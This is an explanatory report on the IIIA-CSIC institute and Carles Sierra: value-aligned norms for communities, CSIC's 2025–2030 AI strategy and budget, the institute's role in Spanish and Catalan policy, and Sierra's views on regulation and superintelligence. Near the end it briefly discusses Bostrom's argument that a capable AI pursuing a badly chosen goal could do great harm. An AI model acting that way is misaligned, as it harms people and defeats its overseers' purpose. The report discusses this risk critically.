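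None of the experiments on norms or rewards described here used a large language model, the technology behind chatbots. CORDIS lists three VALAWAI papers on such models, including one on whether models that process images can detect values, but Sierra wrote none of them. In one case at the institute, Freitas dos Santos, Osman and Schorlemmer added small trainable modules to an existing language model to detect rule-breaking in online communities. That could help to enforce a norm, but it doesn't make a chatbot's own behaviour serve a value. A norm can in principle govern any agent, including a chatbot, because it applies from outside the agent. Scoring a norm is harder for chatbots, since an open conversation has no short list of states to compare.

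### Who decides what a value means

All these methods need someone to say what a value means in practice. In his Marbella lecture, Sierra argued that people should control AI as communities rather than as individuals, because individuals make different decisions in similar situations and interpret the same value differently. He illustrated this with a moral question to which 57.1 per cent of psychopaths had answered yes, compared with 13.6 per cent of a control group of nurses. That comparison is extreme, but neighbours in a block of flats could also disagree, though less sharply.

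Sierra also thinks that nobody can guarantee how a fully autonomous system will behave, but that a community can still punish unacceptable behaviour, as the law does, and reward good behaviour, as markets do. His model is the farmers of L'Horta, the irrigated plain around Valencia. Eighty-four of them approved written rules for sharing water on 29 May 1435, some of which were already old. Each farm received water in turn, and a farmer who failed to open his gate in time had to wait for the next round. Neighbours could easily watch one another, elected officials met weekly to settle disputes, and penalties were rare. The political economist Elinor Ostrom used such cases to identify the conditions that let communities manage a shared resource without outside control, and Sierra wants software to help online communities meet those conditions. One of his examples is a group of single mothers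 who use the volunteering app uHelp.

Sierra also told the audience that values are social constructs and that there are "no universals". This seems to conflict with Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory, which underlies Sierra's method and identifies a set of values found across cultures. Montes and Sierra suggest that the two can fit together because a value like equality may matter everywhere but mean one thing in a tax system and another when a couple divides the housework.

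The argument for communities is harder to reconcile with the method itself. In the same slides, Sierra has "the human designer" decide how a value translates into a measurable goal. In the tax experiment, two researchers defined fairness without a vote. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, asks who has the right to make such decisions, and on what basis. A designer could act on a community's instructions, but the method has no step for collecting them. The hospital study would come closest to including one, but it would collect the views of a profession.

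Communities can also be unjust. In L'Horta the right to water came with land, so people without land had no share. One of Ostrom's conditions is that outsiders do not interfere, which leaves nobody to overrule the "wrongful agreements" that the institute warns about. Sierra lists "Is any set of norms acceptable?" among his open research questions.

In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) argue that any fit between norms and values is temporary, because members come and go and their values change. The farmers could raise a problem at the next weekly meeting, but a community that relied on the institute's method would have to notice the change, agree on a new measure and run the search again.

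## The institute's part in Spanish and Catalan AI strategy

Ministries and CSIC's leadership make the main decisions on public AI research in Spain, and the institute's researchers mostly advise them. The researchers' influence is easiest to trace in CSIC's AI strategy for 2025 to 2030. CSIC approved the strategy in 2025, according to its materials science institute in Madrid (ICMM-CSIC), and published it in 2026.

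### From an internal report to a strategy

CSIC began to study what AI would mean for its work in 2019, the year Sierra became director. This led to a white paper on AI, robotics and data science, and to an internal report, coordinated by Sierra, that compared the AI strategies of similar institutions with what existed in Spain and at CSIC. CSIC says this work laid the foundations for the strategy. It lists Sierra as one of four contributors to the strategy. The coordinators were José María Martell, CSIC's vice-president for research, and his adviser Peter Klatt.

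Sierra's report came out of AIHUB, the internal network that CSIC created in 2021 and the institute leads. AIHUB started with centres that specialise in AI, robotics or mathematics. Groups from other fields then joined because they use AI, for example to design drugs, work out who wrote a text or find galaxies. The network had about 400 researchers in 45 centres in 2023 and now has more than 500 in 53, over two fifths of CSIC's centres. Many of these researchers are biologists, chemists or historians who apply AI rather than develop it, so the growth mostly reflects the spread of AI into other fields.

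AIHUB also trains people. Its postdoctoral programme ALLIES, which the European Union co-finances, is due to bring 17 researchers to CSIC over three years. Its summer school has one track on the challenges of AI and another for teachers, and CSIC wants to open the school to all its staff.

There is plenty of demand for training. In 2024 CSIC surveyed all its employees about AI, and more than 5,000 replied, or about three in ten. About half of them had used AI tools at work, and 63 per cent saw tasks in their jobs where AI could help, but more than 76 per cent rated their own knowledge of AI as low or very low. People interested in AI were probably more likely to reply, so knowledge across CSIC may have been even lower. More people have surely tried the tools in the two years since the survey.

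### Where the money goes

CSIC divides the strategy into eight axes, which together contain 19 lines of action. It calls the first four axes in the table strategic and the other four enabling.

| Axis | Lines | Budget | Largest item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 3 | €8.45m | Pilot projects using AI in research (€6.45m) |
| Transfer to industry | 2 | €0.54m | Start-up accelerator (€0.30m) |
| Management | 2 | €2.15m | Generative AI for planning and reports (€1.55m) |
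| AI ecosystem | 3 | €1.26m | Shared space for scientific data (€1.20m) |
| Learning | 2 | €13.49m | 60 research and technical posts, plus student grants (€10.34m) |
| Talent | 2 | €4.58m | Visiting chairs and senior researchers (€3.33m) |
| Infrastructure | 3 | €7.60m | Larger supercomputer (€6.30m) |
| International role | 2 | €0.33m | European programmes and networks (€0.16m each) |
| Total | 19 | €38.40m | |

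The total is modest for an organisation of 17,000 people, at about €375 per person a year. It isn't guaranteed, because CSIC makes both the timetable and the funding depend on the money available. The largest item, €10.34 million for new posts and student grants, is the most at risk because CSIC plans to spend 96 per cent of it in 2028 or later. A tight budget in those years could remove much of the strategy. By contrast, €3 million of the €3.2 million planned for 2025 was for the supercomputer.

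CSIC admits that it has limited infrastructure and staff for frontier AI research, that its groups adopt AI without coordination, and that it rarely leads strategic European projects on AI. It also expects private companies to make it harder to recruit and keep specialists. The strategy addresses some of these problems, but nearly half the money goes to the learning and talent axes, and the largest science item pays for applications of AI. It is more a plan to get scientists to use AI well than to compete with the companies that build the most advanced models.

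Some of the bigger investments come from outside the strategy. CSIC is to co-lead a European "AI factory" in Galicia, which will offer computing power and technical support for health research. That project has €82 million, more than twice the strategy's entire budget.

CSIC also aligns its work with the Spanish government's 2024 AI strategy, which covers areas such as supercomputing, public language models and the use of AI in public administration. It proposes a national round table where universities, the royal academies and the digital industry would agree on research priorities and policies for the ethical use of AI. The round table has no budget. The institute takes part in the national strategy largely through CSIC, so its role depends on what CSIC asks it to do.

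### Ethics in the strategy

CSIC bases the strategy on four ethical principles: honesty, respect, reliability and responsibility. These closely match the principles in the European code of conduct for research integrity and mainly concern how scientists should behave. A working group that includes members of CSIC's ethics committee is to write guidelines and may produce a white paper. Its concerns include reviews carried out by AI without human supervision, and researchers who accept an AI system's results without analysing them properly. CSIC applied human supervision to the strategy itself, using generative AI for some of the drafting and having people check every section.

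This differs from the institute's work on ethics. A guideline might be that biologists should check a chatbot's summary of a paper, whereas Sierra's method is meant to determine whether a rule for machines serves a value such as equality. One subject in the group's brief is closer to the institute's expertise, namely alternatives to machine learning that need less data and may be more sustainable. The institute's logic and reasoning department has worked on such methods for decades.

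The ethics group shares a budget line of €60,000, or 0.16 per cent of the total, with a study of AI's impact on research and society. Actual spending on ethics will be higher because CSIC also plans to include the subject in its €3.15 million training programme. Guidelines cost little to write, and ICMM-CSIC reports that CSIC has already published a decalogue and guidelines on the proper use of AI.

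### What CSIC asks of the institute

CSIC's presidency, vice-presidencies and general secretariat are responsible for the 19 lines, in one case together with CSIC's foundation, and the institute is not in charge of any. The institute's most specific task is to provide technical support for up to six pilot projects that use AI to simplify administrative work, with a total budget of €600,000. The pilots could save staff a lot of time, but they have little to do with the institute's research on values.

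The institute's larger role is through AIHUB, a network that CSIC expects to carry out many of the planned actions. Its experts are to help build a language model for science, and it could also represent Spain in new European networks for AI in science. This gives the institute influence over how CSIC puts the strategy into practice, but the central offices control the budget.

On 30 June 2026, CSIC announced an agreement with Banco Santander on "advanced and responsible" AI for banking, which it presented as part of the strategy (CSIC, 2026). The agreement lasts three years, can be extended, and provides for future research projects, industrial doctorates and training. The bank mentions explainable systems, bias and data privacy among its interests. These subjects would suit the institute, but the announcement does not name it or give the agreement's value.

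The other event is more clearly a gain for the institute, because it gives one of its researchers direct access to CSIC's president. Jesús Cerquides, who leads the institute's learning systems department, joined CSIC's leadership team in February 2026 and advises its presidency on AI, though his field is machine learning rather than values. His formal appointment to the Barcelona-based post came on 31 August, according to BOE's *Resolución de 31 de agosto de 2026* (2026), after a call for candidates in July. On a visit to the materials science institute, Cerquides said that AI now played a part in every stage of research, from finding gaps in the literature to designing experiments.

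### In Catalonia

The Catalan government launched its own AI strategy in 2020, covering research, training, data, companies' use of AI, and ethics. AIRA, the strategy's research alliance, is meant to help Catalan groups work together. Barcelona also has a unit of ELLIS, a European network of machine-learning laboratories.

Sierra took part in the public debate around that strategy. With López de Mántaras and Almeda, he wrote *AI*, an editorial from about 2020 that introduced a special issue of a magazine published by the Catalan government's think tank. They called the Catalan AI sector "arguably the strongest in southern Europe" and counted 116 AI start-ups in January 2019. They also presented a Catalan charter of digital rights that calls for transparent algorithms. The editorial shows that the think tank listened to people from the institute, but not that those people shaped the strategy.

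In its 2024 report, IIIA-CSIC claims growing influence in Catalonia and Spain and says it helps to shape the "ethical, social, and strategic directions of AI". Sierra's internal report and the leadership of AIHUB support the claim for Spain. The case for Catalonia is weaker, because the Catalan government chose the University of Girona to host the AI ethics observatory it set up in 2020.

The Barcelona Supercomputing Center is far larger than the institute, with more than a thousand staff. It runs one of Europe's most powerful supercomputers, opened its own AI institute in 2025 and leads ALIA, Spain's project for public language models in Spanish and the country's other official languages. CSIC wants its €1.6 million language model for science to work alongside ALIA, and plans to adapt existing models instead of training one from scratch. CSIC is only an indirect member of the Spanish Supercomputing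 Network, which the Barcelona centre coordinates. Becoming a full member is one of the strategy's 19 lines.

The two centres have different strengths, and their researchers sometimes work together. A schools programme described by Fundació Recerca (2024) planned to send scientists from the institute, the supercomputing centre and the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona to five schools. One of its four topics was "AI with moral values", which is close to the institute's own research, and the institute has expertise in it that the larger centre's computing power can't replace.

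### Sierra on regulation and risk

Sierra was president of the European Association for Artificial Intelligence, a federation of national AI societies, from 2020 to 2024. Spanish politicians consult AI experts partly through Oficina C, the science advice office of the Congress of Deputies. In November 2024 the office presented four reports, one of them on AI in education, to an audience that included 18 deputies, according to its *Memoria de actividades de la Oficina de Ciencia y Tecnología del Congreso* (2025). Deputies then met experts on each report in private. Sierra's participation is unconfirmed.

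In *Reflexiones sobre los Sistemas Actuales de Inteligencia Artificial*, an article from soon after the European Parliament passed the EU's AI Act, Sierra argues that AI needs ethical oversight and regulation but that laws take years while the technology changes quickly. His example is the duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, which doesn't stop a student from handing in a chatbot's answer as her own work. He mentions a proposal that companies should release tools for detecting AI-generated text along with the systems that produce it. He doesn't discuss the pause in training powerful models that an open letter called for in March 2023.

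Some of the article's details are unreliable or out of date. Sierra says the Act defines AI by a list of techniques, but that definition comes from the 2021 proposal, and the final law has a broader one. He also argues that language models fundamentally cannot reason, and illustrates this with a puzzle about a runner who overtakes the person in tenth place. Current models solve such puzzles easily, along with far harder problems.

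His main proposal doesn't depend on those details. He wants a "social contract" in which communities, rather than engineers who know little about their culture, decide what rights they will give up to a technology and what benefits they expect in return. The proposal is in line with his 2025 lecture. He doesn't explain how a community would negotiate with a company that has millions of users in other countries.

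In *Sobre la falsa elección entre la regulación y la innovación*, presented at AIHUB's summer school in July 2025, Casanovas (2025), who is also at the institute, rejected the idea that a country must choose between regulation and innovation.

Sierra discusses superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, in his chapter of *Ingeniería de la inteligencia artificial responsable* (Alonso Betanzos, Peña and colleagues, 2026), a book he edited with three others. He rejects what he calls "catastrophist" talk of machines that end humanity, which he says misinforms the public. He suggests that some of the prominent people and large companies behind it may have economic motives.

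In the chapter, Sierra separates two meanings of consciousness, subjective experience (such as feeling pain) and what he calls awareness, which is the ability to represent something and use that information. He wants machines to be aware of values in this second sense and argues that they don't need subjective experience for that. He also concludes that current AI systems have no moral standing, because nothing is good or bad for them, and that switching one off therefore raises no ethical problem. But he acknowledges that some philosophers base moral standing on intelligence or social relationships instead, and that the status of advanced systems would be debatable on those criteria.

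The same distinction weakens Sierra's case against fearing a catastrophe, because if a machine can respect values without being conscious, as he argues, it can presumably violate them too. He says that the fear of superintelligence assumes a machine will become conscious and decide that the world would work better without people. The best-known version of the argument, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Sierra cites, argues instead that a very capable system could do great harm while pursuing a badly chosen goal, even if it isn't conscious.

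López de Mántaras and his colleagues had expressed similar doubts in their earlier joint editorial. They called the assumptions behind superintelligence "extremely unlikely" and thought that AI with general human abilities was very far away. AI has since advanced much faster than they expected. In the same editorial, they treated weapons that choose whom to kill without human control as a serious danger and agreed with contributors who wanted to ban them.
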